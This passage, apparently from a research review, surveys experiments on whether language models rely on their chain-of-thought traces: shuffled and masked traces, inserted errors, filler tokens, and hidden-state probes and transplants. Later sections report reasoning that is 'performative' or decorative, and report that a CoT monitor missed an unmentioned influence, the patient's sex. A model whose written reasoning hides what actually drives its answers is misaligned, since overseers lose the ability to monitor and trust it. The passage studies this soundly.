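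In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Hwang and colleagues kept the middle of each trace but excluded it when calculating the weight updates. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 34.5%, compared with 25.8% under ordinary training, and a version with further training averaged 52.4%, compared with 51.2%. Since the models still wrote complete traces, the improvement must come from what they learned and not from shorter reasoning.

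### Skills the models already had

Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that a model already has. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B solved 19% of MATH problems and 39% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, when the prompt contained four worked examples. Its best scores after training on human-written solutions were the same. Training on thousands of correct solutions for MATH and hundreds for GSM8K apparently added nothing beyond what four examples in the prompt could bring out.

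Li, Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled several answers from each original model and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. With 2 to 16 samples, the original models did about as well as the fine-tuned ones with a single answer. Models that gained little from extra samples also gained little from fine-tuning. So the original models could already produce many of the right solutions, and fine-tuning made them do so more reliably.

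Skills from pretraining can also make up for missing parts of a trace. With the smaller training set, Hwang and colleagues found that cutting the middle of traces helped only models that already scored above roughly 60% to 65% on tests of general knowledge, probably because weaker models couldn't fill in what was missing.

A good score after training on wrong traces can therefore mean that the traces taught the model something useful, that they led it to use a skill it already had, or that they did not damage that skill. The small maze models had no such skills before training, so their large gain over models trained without traces must have come from the training data. For a pretrained model, researchers need to compare the result with both the same model trained on answers alone and the original model given a good prompt.

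Tasks that the original model can't do are a better test. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 = 57. Chandra and colleagues' three small models solved none of these puzzles without worked examples and at most 16% with four. After training on wrong-answer solutions, they solved 16% to 21%, so they learned something even from these. After training on right-answer solutions by the same model, they solved 34% to 38%. Correct solutions thus added another 16 to 20 points on this task, for which pretraining had given the models little ability.

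## Shuffling, masking and altering a finished trace

Li, Cao and colleagues found that shuffling the steps of training traces erased the benefit of training on them. But if a model writes a trace in the normal order and researchers then shuffle the lines, the model can often still answer from it. The two results are compatible because in the second case the model finishes reasoning before the shuffling.

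Chen and colleagues had three open models, OLMo-3.1-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer questions using damaged versions of their own finished traces. The questions included 30 competition problems with whole-number answers from AIME 2025, and each model wrote ten traces for each of these problems. The other questions came from CodeElo, where each answer is a working program, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options.

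### Why the model has to answer at once

When Chen and colleagues deleted the whole trace and let the models write freely, OLMo still solved 28% of the AIME problems and DeepSeek 46%, by working them out again. When they opened the reply with "Thus, the answer is", both fell to 0%. GPT-OSS scored 7% with free writing and 4% with the forced opening. With an intact trace, free writing and the forced opening gave nearly the same scores, so forcing an immediate answer did not by itself cause the drop.

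Forced answers are a weaker test on the other two benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the models scored 36% to 47% without a trace, so damaging the trace has less room to lower their scores. On CodeElo, the forced answer is a whole program, so a model can still do some work on the problem while writing it.

### Lines, words and tokens

The table gives the percentage of correct forced answers after different kinds of shuffling.

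| Trace | AIME: OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | CodeElo: OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Words shuffled within each line | 72.0 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 3.9 | 36.0 | 65.7 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
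| No trace | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

On AIME, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Shuffling all the words made no clear difference to OLMo or DeepSeek, but GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by about a third. Shuffling tokens, which breaks up words and can run numbers together, removed most or all of the benefit.

The models needed the original trace's own words, so extra computation doesn't explain why the shuffled traces worked. When Chen and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, the models still had a long text to compute over but solved at most 3.3% of the AIME problems.

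Performance fell more on code, where shuffling lines lowered scores by 2.5 to 9.6 points. With all words shuffled, OLMo did worse than with no trace. A program is a long answer whose parts must come in the right order, whereas a number can stay intact when the trace is shuffled. On the science questions, shuffling lines made no difference to GPT-OSS's or DeepSeek's scores and lowered OLMo's by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

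Ordinary training on text is apparently enough to teach a model to find an answer in a disordered passage, without training in reasoning. A version of OLMo that had only been pretrained scored 78.7% on AIME with the lines of the trace shuffled and 78.3% with the words shuffled.

### One trace under several edits

One of the AIME problems asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. The trace that Chen and colleagues print goes roughly as follows:

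1. 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56.
2. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 is greater than 16, which leaves 28 and 56.
3. So b is 21 or 49.
4. The sum is 21 + 49 = 70.

The trace then checks the result and repeats it, stating the answer, 70, seven times in all. The next table shows what remains of the fourth step after each edit, and GPT-OSS's accuracy on all the AIME problems after the same edit.

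| Edit | What remains of the fourth step | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The sum is 21 + 49 = 70 | 91.3 |
| Shuffle lines | The same line, in another place | 90.9 |
| Remove all letters | 21 + 49 = 70 | 90.0 |
| Remove letters, shuffle lines | 21 + 49 = 70, in another place | 83.3 |
| Mask the answer | The sum is 21 + 49 = ■ | 73.3 |
| Remove letters and the answer | 21 + 49 = | 58.7 |
| Remove letters, shuffle words | The numbers, scattered through the trace | 37.3 |
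| Mask all digits | The sum is ■■ + ■■ = ■■ | 0.0 |

The difficult part of this problem is seeing that b + 7 must divide 56, and the model worked that out while writing the trace. After most of the edits, it only has to find the result in the trace. When the answer is masked, it has to add 21 and 49, which it can do without writing anything. Masking the answer lowered scores by 18 points overall, so the models often relied on the stated answer but could usually work it out from the rest of the trace.

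If a damaged trace helps because some of its information survives, the kind of damage should matter more than the amount, as it does here. The 0% score after masking digits is not surprising, since every AIME answer is a number and GPT-OSS scored only 4% with no trace.

Chen and colleagues' results show that the prose in a mathematical trace is redundant only while other clues remain, which qualifies their conclusion that it is redundant. With the letters and the answer masked, GPT-OSS scored 68.1% if it could see the question and 18.8% if it could not. With the question removed but the trace intact, it scored 89.3%. The model can work out what the numbers mean from either the question or the prose, so removing both lowers its score far more than removing either one. Chen and colleagues ran the masking tests only with GPT-OSS on AIME, so we don't know how far this extends to other models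 and subjects.

They also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3%. When the lines were shuffled as well, it fell from 90.9% to 86.3%. The model therefore doesn't just pick the most frequent candidate. But the false sentence was unrelated to the calculations around it, which may have made it easier to ignore than an error in the calculations themselves.

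### Earlier tests on unfinished traces

In three of their 2023 tests, Lanham and colleagues stopped the reasoning partway instead of rewording whole traces, because the last steps almost always state the answer and the model could just repeat it. These tests used the same 175-billion-parameter chat model and multiple-choice tasks as their filler test.

In the early-answering test, researchers cut the trace after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. On the algebra problems in AQuA, the full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model had usually settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

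In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Inserted mistakes changed answers most often on AQuA and least often on the easiest science questions.

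A model can depend on a trace without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the model's answers were the second most sensitive to both kinds of edit, but written reasoning raised its accuracy by only one point.

In the third test, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, then let the original model continue. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that the trace helped through information hidden in its exact wording.

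### Scoring each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure the effect of every step separately. They slightly change the numbers in a step, force an answer immediately after it, and record how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

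score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The first term shows whether the answer depends on the step when the rest of the trace so far is sound. The second shows whether the step can point to the answer without that support. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model.

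Some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered numbers earlier in the trace but left a correct self-check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. So a passage that looks like verification may have no effect on the answer.

However, "decorative" is too strong a word for many of the other steps. If we force an answer right after the first step of the base problem, the model is unlikely to output 70 whether or not we have changed the numbers, because most of the calculation remains. The step would get a low score even though everything later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, as we would expect if the method undervalues early ones.

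The scores are more useful for identifying which steps a model needs when it reads a finished trace. Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed.

### Do models repair the damage?

Repair can't explain why shuffling lines does so little harm on AIME, because the models had no chance to write a correction. Repair matters when the trace contains an error and the model is allowed to continue it.

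In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut the traces of nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They made one of seven edits before each cut, such as adding a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and sampled eight continuations. Most models recovered nearly every time. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

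These models seem to recover mainly by solving the rest of the problem themselves. When von Recum and colleagues handed the edited trace to a different model, success depended almost entirely on the model that continued. Whichever model had written the beginning, QwQ-32B succeeded on 97% to 99% of problems and the smallest model on 65% to 68%. The study also used only problems that every model had already solved, so all of them were capable of reaching a solution. Recovering from the Wikipedia text made each model's own reasoning more than 50% longer on average.

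Rewording did the most consistent harm in mathematics, even though it preserved the meaning. The reworded text contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style. Most then wrote much less and made more mistakes. Lanham and colleagues had found almost no effect from rewording, but their model wrote traces of about four sentences and had no training in long reasoning. In the newer models, the style of the existing text seems to prime how they continue.

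Recovery is much less common on hard problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a trace that had led to a correct answer, cut off the rest and let the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K but 64.5% of the time on a set of harder arithmetic problems, after the same kind of numerical error in each case. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from about 12% to 78%. A small DeepSeek model trained in long reasoning was wrong less often, at most 17% of the time on any of three broad test sets.

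Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation they can explain to task difficulty. The kind of error still mattered a great deal on the hard arithmetic problems, where errors in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer was right, led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time. A model can ignore a false claim and keep calculating, but a false number becomes part of its next calculation.

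We can't tell from their results how often a model noticed the error. The share of correct continuations counted as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that classified the outputs. Only the split between right and wrong answers was stable.

A model may also tolerate edits to its trace because the trace wasn't helping. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained small models to solve equations by listing operations such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Some models also wrote out the current equation after every operation, which made them more accurate. When each operation had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random one that the model could undo, the model that wrote out every equation got 190 answers right and the model that wrote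 none got 428. But without these replacements, the model that wrote no equations was no more accurate than one trained to answer without reasoning.

### Errors that disappear from the answer

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describes a model that recovered from an error only after its reasoning had ended. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers began the model's reasoning with the false sum 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued to 10 eggs and $20 without correcting the mistake. After the reasoning ended, it wrote a short solution with 3 + 4 = 7, 9 eggs and the right answer, $18.

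Three DeepSeek-R1 models did this on 55% to 77% of GSM8K problems. Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error internally and correct it without saying so. A simpler explanation is that the models solve the problem again in the final solution, which also includes written steps. Two of the three models recovered more often when the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the false sum, and the third recovered about as often either way.

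Phan and colleagues hid the question to rule out the models solving it afresh, and the models still recovered 41% to 67% of the time. But in the printed example, the damaged trace still includes the 16 eggs available, the 3 the owner eats and the 4 used for muffins. The model can redo the sum from those numbers, so the test doesn't distinguish hidden error detection from recalculation using the surviving information. A better test would force the model to give only a number immediately after the reasoning.

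A model's recovery from an inserted error is also weak evidence that it can recover from its own errors. When Phan and colleagues left the traces unaltered, at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer, while 4% to 16% had wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. A model can usually redo a sum that someone else has falsified, but it tends to make its own mistakes on problems that are hard for it.

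Models correct some of their own mistakes before they finish reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on a set of competition problems, models trained for long reasoning recovered from 40.8% of detected failures and ordinary chat models from 17.8%. Detecting an error is a different ability from fixing it, however. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's hidden states whether its trace was correct, but could not use that signal to correct the errors.

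### Reading a trace and learning from one

Because deleting steps or adding errors changes the information in a trace, a change in the answer doesn't show whether the model used the reasoning or only reacted to the new content. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, therefore change only the order. Their score compares the probability of the model's answer after the original trace with its average probability after M shuffled versions:

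score = ℓ(original) − (1/M) × [ℓ(shuffle 1) + … + ℓ(shuffle M)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, calculated with a copy of the model from before the training. ℓ can show that the answer has become less probable even if the answer stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' line-shuffling test on AIME, the answer usually stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues used the score as an extra reward for correct answers in reinforcement learning. They trained Google's Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. It solved 46.8% of the new puzzles, compared with 41.8% when they rewarded correctness alone. When they instead rewarded sensitivity to a shortened trace, it solved 34.2%, less than the 37.0% it solved before this training.

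The gain from the order reward is 25 puzzles out of 500. A model might also raise the score just by stating its result in the last line, since shuffling would usually move that line away from the answer. Still, the experiment suggests that order can matter for learning to reason even when it hardly matters for reading an answer from a finished trace.

A model reading a finished trace can attend to every line at once, so it can use a result wherever it appears. But a model trained on shuffled traces learns to state results before deriving them. Chen and colleagues' tests don't support their suggestion that models might one day generate reasoning steps in parallel, because the models wrote every trace sequentially.

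Nadgir and colleagues show that transformers learn much more easily when the structure of their data is visible. They trained small transformers on sequences that followed simple rules, then disguised the same rules with a code that changed from one part of the sequence to the next. The transformers needed many more examples to learn the disguised sequences.

Tolerance of false content doesn't carry over either. GPT-OSS ignored false answers that outnumbered the true one three to one. But the small model that Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned was 5 points less accurate when a quarter of its training solutions were completely flawed than when all of them reached the right answer.

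Some edits are harmless in both settings. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned another Nvidia model on 300 of its own traces after removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Its reasoning on competition problems shrank from an average of 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Unlike a shuffled trace, a shortened one keeps the remaining steps in their original order.

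## What hidden states show about where the computation happens

Editing a trace shows which text a model needs, but not where in the network the computation happens. With open models, researchers can also read and change the hidden states. This matters most for filler tokens such as dots, because readers can't tell from the text whether the model is working on the question.

### One sum across a row of dots

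One of Brauer and colleagues' questions asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), which is 80. After the question, the prompt contains the label "Filler:", a row of dots and the label "Answer:".

The researchers first measured attention. At each layer, a position divides 100% of its attention among the positions it draws on. In DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gives most of its attention to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, the share given to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40 of about 60. With filler, the question gets only 3% to 4% at that layer, while the filler gets 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. Information can therefore pass from the question to the filler and then to the answer, but attention weights don't show what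 information passes or whether it affects the answer.

The researchers examined the hidden states with the logit lens, which takes the step that turns a top-layer hidden state into next-token probabilities and applies it to hidden states from lower layers. For each layer and position, they checked how often the highest-ranked number was one of the values in the sum. The table shows where each value was easiest to read in 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots.

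| Value | In the example | Best place to read it | Ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 74 | The "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7 |
| Second atomic number | 6 | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8 |
| Sum | 80 | The answering position, layer 59 | 88.5 |

With filler, the two atomic numbers appear at different positions, and the sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. Without filler, the sum is also easy to read at the answering position when the model is right, but the two atomic numbers are fainter and not separated by position. The extra positions seem to give the model room to recall the two facts separately.

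When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the atomic numbers could still be read from its hidden states, but the correct sum was mostly missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model recalled both numbers but failed to add them. The missing sum alone is weak evidence, because a model about to write a wrong number is unlikely to have the right one in its last layers. The presence of both atomic numbers is stronger evidence, because it rules out failed recall as the usual cause of the errors.

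### Transplanting stored states

A value might be readable in a hidden state without affecting the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on two questions that differed in one value, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. At the filler positions of one run, they replaced the stored numbers that attention uses with those from the other run, called the donor, and changed nothing else.

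If the filler positions hold information that the model uses, the donor's answer should become more likely. The table shows how far that answer rose in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens and how often the model gave it as its answer.

| Task | Dots | Donor answer's rank before | Places gained | Model gave donor's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 100 | 96 | 85 | 13 |
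| Two facts, first one differs | 50 | 88 | 70 | 7.4 |
| Two facts, second one differs | 50 | 90 | 58 | 2.8 |
| System of equations | 100 | 236 | 221 | 6.4 |

The transplant made the donor's answer much more likely, but the model seldom gave it. One probable reason is that the answering position could still attend to the original question, which conflicted with the transplanted filler. On problems with one fact plus a number, the model gave the donor's answer 22% of the time when the donor run had been right and the receiving run wrong. On systems of equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, usually to something other than the donor's answer.

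In the two-fact task with 50 dots, the first atomic number was readable with the logit lens at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 raised the donor's answer by 65 places, almost as much as transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12 places and never made the model give the donor's answer. This is good causal evidence that DeepSeek V3 stores facts about the question at particular filler positions and uses them when it answers.

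### Filler compared with written working

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written working on the systems of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, finding 3da − 79 produces the values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164 in order.

Without filler, the intermediate values appear at the answering position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 filler dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its working, each value appears just before the model writes it.

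The limit on serial depth predicts this, since only written values can return to the bottom layer. The researchers compared averages over 500 problems from one task by eye, and they don't claim that the model runs a different algorithm in each case.

### Recovering values without knowing them

These analyses looked for values the researchers already knew. An outside observer wouldn't know them, so Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the values from the hidden states alone:

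1. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers.
2. They subtracted each token's average score across all questions, to remove tokens that appear because of the prompt's format.
3. They added up the remaining scores and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. They gave this list to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked what the first model had been thinking about. Sonnet saw neither the question nor the answer, but the request told it whether to look for numbers or a name.

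The table shows how often this recovered the intermediate value, or both values in the two-fact task. For the equations, the target was the value of the variable in the question, which is 81 in the example above.

| Task | Model | In the top two tokens (%) | In Sonnet's top two guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 82.3 |
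| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 90.0 |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

When Sonnet received the list from a different question, it almost never named the right values, so it was not just guessing from the type of task. On the two-fact task, it also relied on words in the list. With only the numbers left in, Sonnet's success rate fell to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2, about the same as taking the top two numbers. In one printed list, the leading entries included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune" and 93, the atomic number of neptunium.

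In another control, the researchers replaced both atomic numbers with random ones and left the words in place. Sonnet still named both correct numbers for 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's questions and 28.2% of Kimi K2's. In these cases, Sonnet must have worked out the numbers from other entries in the list, such as the names of elements, although Brauer and colleagues conclude that it chooses among values already there. The names also came from the hidden states, so the hidden states did contain the information, but the 82.3% figure overstates how often the numbers themselves are readable.

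The method has only been shown to work under favourable conditions, mainly on correctly answered questions whose intermediate values are single numbers or names. The logit lens finds only information that resembles a word in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss computation in attention patterns or a plan that no single word describes. It also requires access to the hidden states, which outsiders don't have for Claude or Gemini.

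### A gain without access to the question

In DeepSeek V3, the filler positions hold information about the question, but Baherwani and colleagues found that this information isn't always why filler helps. They first had Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code. As filler, animal names helped the model more than Fibonacci numbers did, and the researchers looked for the reason.

They copied the hidden states at all filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. The table gives the share of the accuracy gap that each copy closed. Negative values mean accuracy fell.

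| Layer copied | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closed (%) | 95 | 93 | 111 | 114 | 79 | 54 | 40 | −13 | −7 | −6 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit originates in early layers, but the high figure at layer 0 doesn't show that any useful computation takes place there. A hidden state at that layer contains little more than the token itself, so copying it has nearly the same effect as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names.

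The decline after layer 30 is more informative. Copying hidden states at layer 30 closed the whole gap, while copying them at layer 70 or above closed none of it. If later positions had needed something from the filler's lower layers, the copy at layer 30 would have come too late. Later positions therefore probably take what they need from the filler between layers 30 and 70. The researchers caution that the early hidden states may only steer later computation, without containing any results. The test also compares two kinds of filler, so it can't show why filler is better than none.

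Probes are small classifiers that predict something from a model's hidden states. A probe trained on the average hidden state across the filler at layer 75 predicted the correct count 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers. Without filler, a probe reached 56.0%, and chance was 20%. This evidence is only correlational, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

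Their test on four-digit multiplication gives a clearer result. With no worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B solved 57.3% of problems without filler and 60.9% with a counting filler. When the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, the model still solved 60.7%. In another set of runs, the scores were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%, in the same order. The gains are small, but blocking attention from the filler to the question removed almost none of the gain in the first set and none in the second.

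If filler tokens can't attend to anything before them, the model can't work on the question at their positions. A hidden state at a filler position depends on the token there, its position, and the information it receives from other positions through attention. Suppose the question is 4,321 × 8,765. Without attention to earlier tokens, the filler's hidden states are the same for this question as for any other of the same length, so they can't contain a partial product of these two numbers.

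Such filler can still shift positions and attention or act as a cue. The tokens after it can attend to the question, so the model could be doing the multiplication at those tokens. The result also doesn't carry over to DeepSeek V3. Transplanting its filler states between questions had an effect, so those states were not the same for every question.

### How tokens before the question can matter

Uninformative tokens might change an answer by affecting the model's attention. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of symbols such as slashes before mathematics problems, so the model couldn't use those positions to process the question. All six models tested scored higher on MATH-500, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

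Attention weights have to add up to 100%, so the slashes take weight away from the other tokens. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another. If 100 slashes take 0.1% each, the words are left with 54% and 36%. The slashes also add nearly the same small contribution at every position. The new result of attention is therefore roughly

new output = λ × old output + constant shift,

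where λ is the share of attention left for the original tokens, 0.9 in this example.

The output of attention then goes to a part of the layer called the MLP, which computes many values called activations. Shi and colleagues found that the slashes reduced the number of first-layer activations close to zero. Digits and mathematical operators normally have more of these than other tokens, so the researchers suggest that the change makes numbers and operators stand out more.

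They tested the idea by pushing near-zero activations away from zero directly, without adding any tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Meaningless tokens | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
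| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The results fit the activation-shift explanation, but two changes can raise scores by similar amounts for different reasons. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a two-point gain is less than one extra problem on average. Shi and colleagues also report that the tokens' effect depends heavily on their number and placement. An activation shift could account for a gain like Qwen3-235B's, which persisted when the filler couldn't attend to the question. It is a poor explanation for the larger gains in Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, which largely or entirely disappeared when researchers moved the filler before the question.

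### Answers that come before the reasoning

Hidden states can also contain a model's answer long before its written CoT gives one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B through their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. At each stage they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

- A probe read the hidden states up to that point.
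- The model had to answer immediately.
- Another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

The probe had to combine hidden states from many positions. Probes that used a single position performed near chance.

Results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods predicted the answer well from the start, while the monitor could identify it only later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where a value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the hidden states did. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks differed less, at 0.435 and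 0.227.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the hidden states already indicate an answer with high confidence but the model keeps writing as if the question were open. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A probe on the model's hidden states had assigned over 90% probability to the final answer since the first step.

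However, reasoning can still be useful after a probe becomes confident, because it can check the predicted answer and sometimes change it. In another example, the model was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached about 90% confidence in the answer that is correct for Python 2. The model's later reasoning took the difference between the versions into account, and both its answer and the probe's prediction changed.

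The paper also reports that changes of course, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Its figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU show a weaker pattern. These events made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction.

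If the probe is right early, the reasoning can be cut short. Ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the reasoning text on these questions therefore added little to accuracy.

### Predicting an answer and causing it

Probes and forced answers don't show that the early hidden states cause the final answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to test whether they do, using five small Gemma and Qwen models on yes-or-no questions. They averaged the hidden states just before the CoT over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", then subtracted the same average for "no" to get a direction from "no" to "yes".

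They then measured how well this direction predicted the answers to new questions, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports. On logical deduction, where CoT helped most overall, it was only 0.69 to 0.88. This matches the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. But Gemma 2 2B had an AUC of just 0.69 on logical deduction and gained nothing from CoT there, so an unpredictable answer doesn't always mean that the written reasoning helps.

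Adding the direction to the hidden states often reversed the model's answer, more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. In one example, the model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. So the direction can influence the answer. But because the researchers kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning, the experiment doesn't show that the hidden state before the reasoning had already determined the answer. In a model trained for long reasoning, neither kind of direction changed many answers.

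A model's answer can still depend on its reasoning text even when the answer is predictable in advance. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with misleading reasoning on the anachronism questions, where prediction was nearly perfect, and every model changed more than half of the answers it had gotten right.

### What passes through the written tokens

Written numbers are part of the computation when later steps use them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that in long multiplication, changing one intermediate number in the CoT often changed the final result in the expected way. This finding and the altered calculations from the editing experiments are causal evidence that some results reach later steps through the text.

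A written token's hidden states contain more information than the word itself. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied individual hidden states from a written solution into a run where the model had to answer a GSM8K problem directly. Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems with CoT and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the CoT had gone wrong, at least one copied state led to the right answer.

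That figure overstates how much of the solution a hidden state contains. The researchers tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers, or about 1,600 attempts for a 100-token solution, and counted a problem as recovered if any attempt worked. On average, about a fifth to a third of the attempts at a given layer succeeded in this model. After a successful copy, the model often wrote out its reasoning, so the copied state may not have supplied a solution but made the model start solving the problem in text.

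Two results support that reading. States from the beginning of the CoT worked better than those from the end, although more of the solution exists by the end, and states from verbs worked about twice as often as those from the results of calculations. Random vectors of the same size produced the right answer in 20.7% of the cases where a copied state had done so. The rest of the effect depends on what the state contained, but those contents could be a cue to reason step by step.

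An answer can depend both on the text and on computation that the text never mentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to make difficult medical diagnoses. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model would almost never have given without a CoT, but the CoT almost never mentioned this influence. Some of what determined these answers therefore entered through the hidden states, even though the written reasoning was necessary.

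Transplants show that DeepSeek V3 uses facts and intermediate results stored at filler positions, and edits to written numbers show that models use some results from their text. The probes on Qwen3-235B's filler and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning provide only correlational evidence about where the computation happens.

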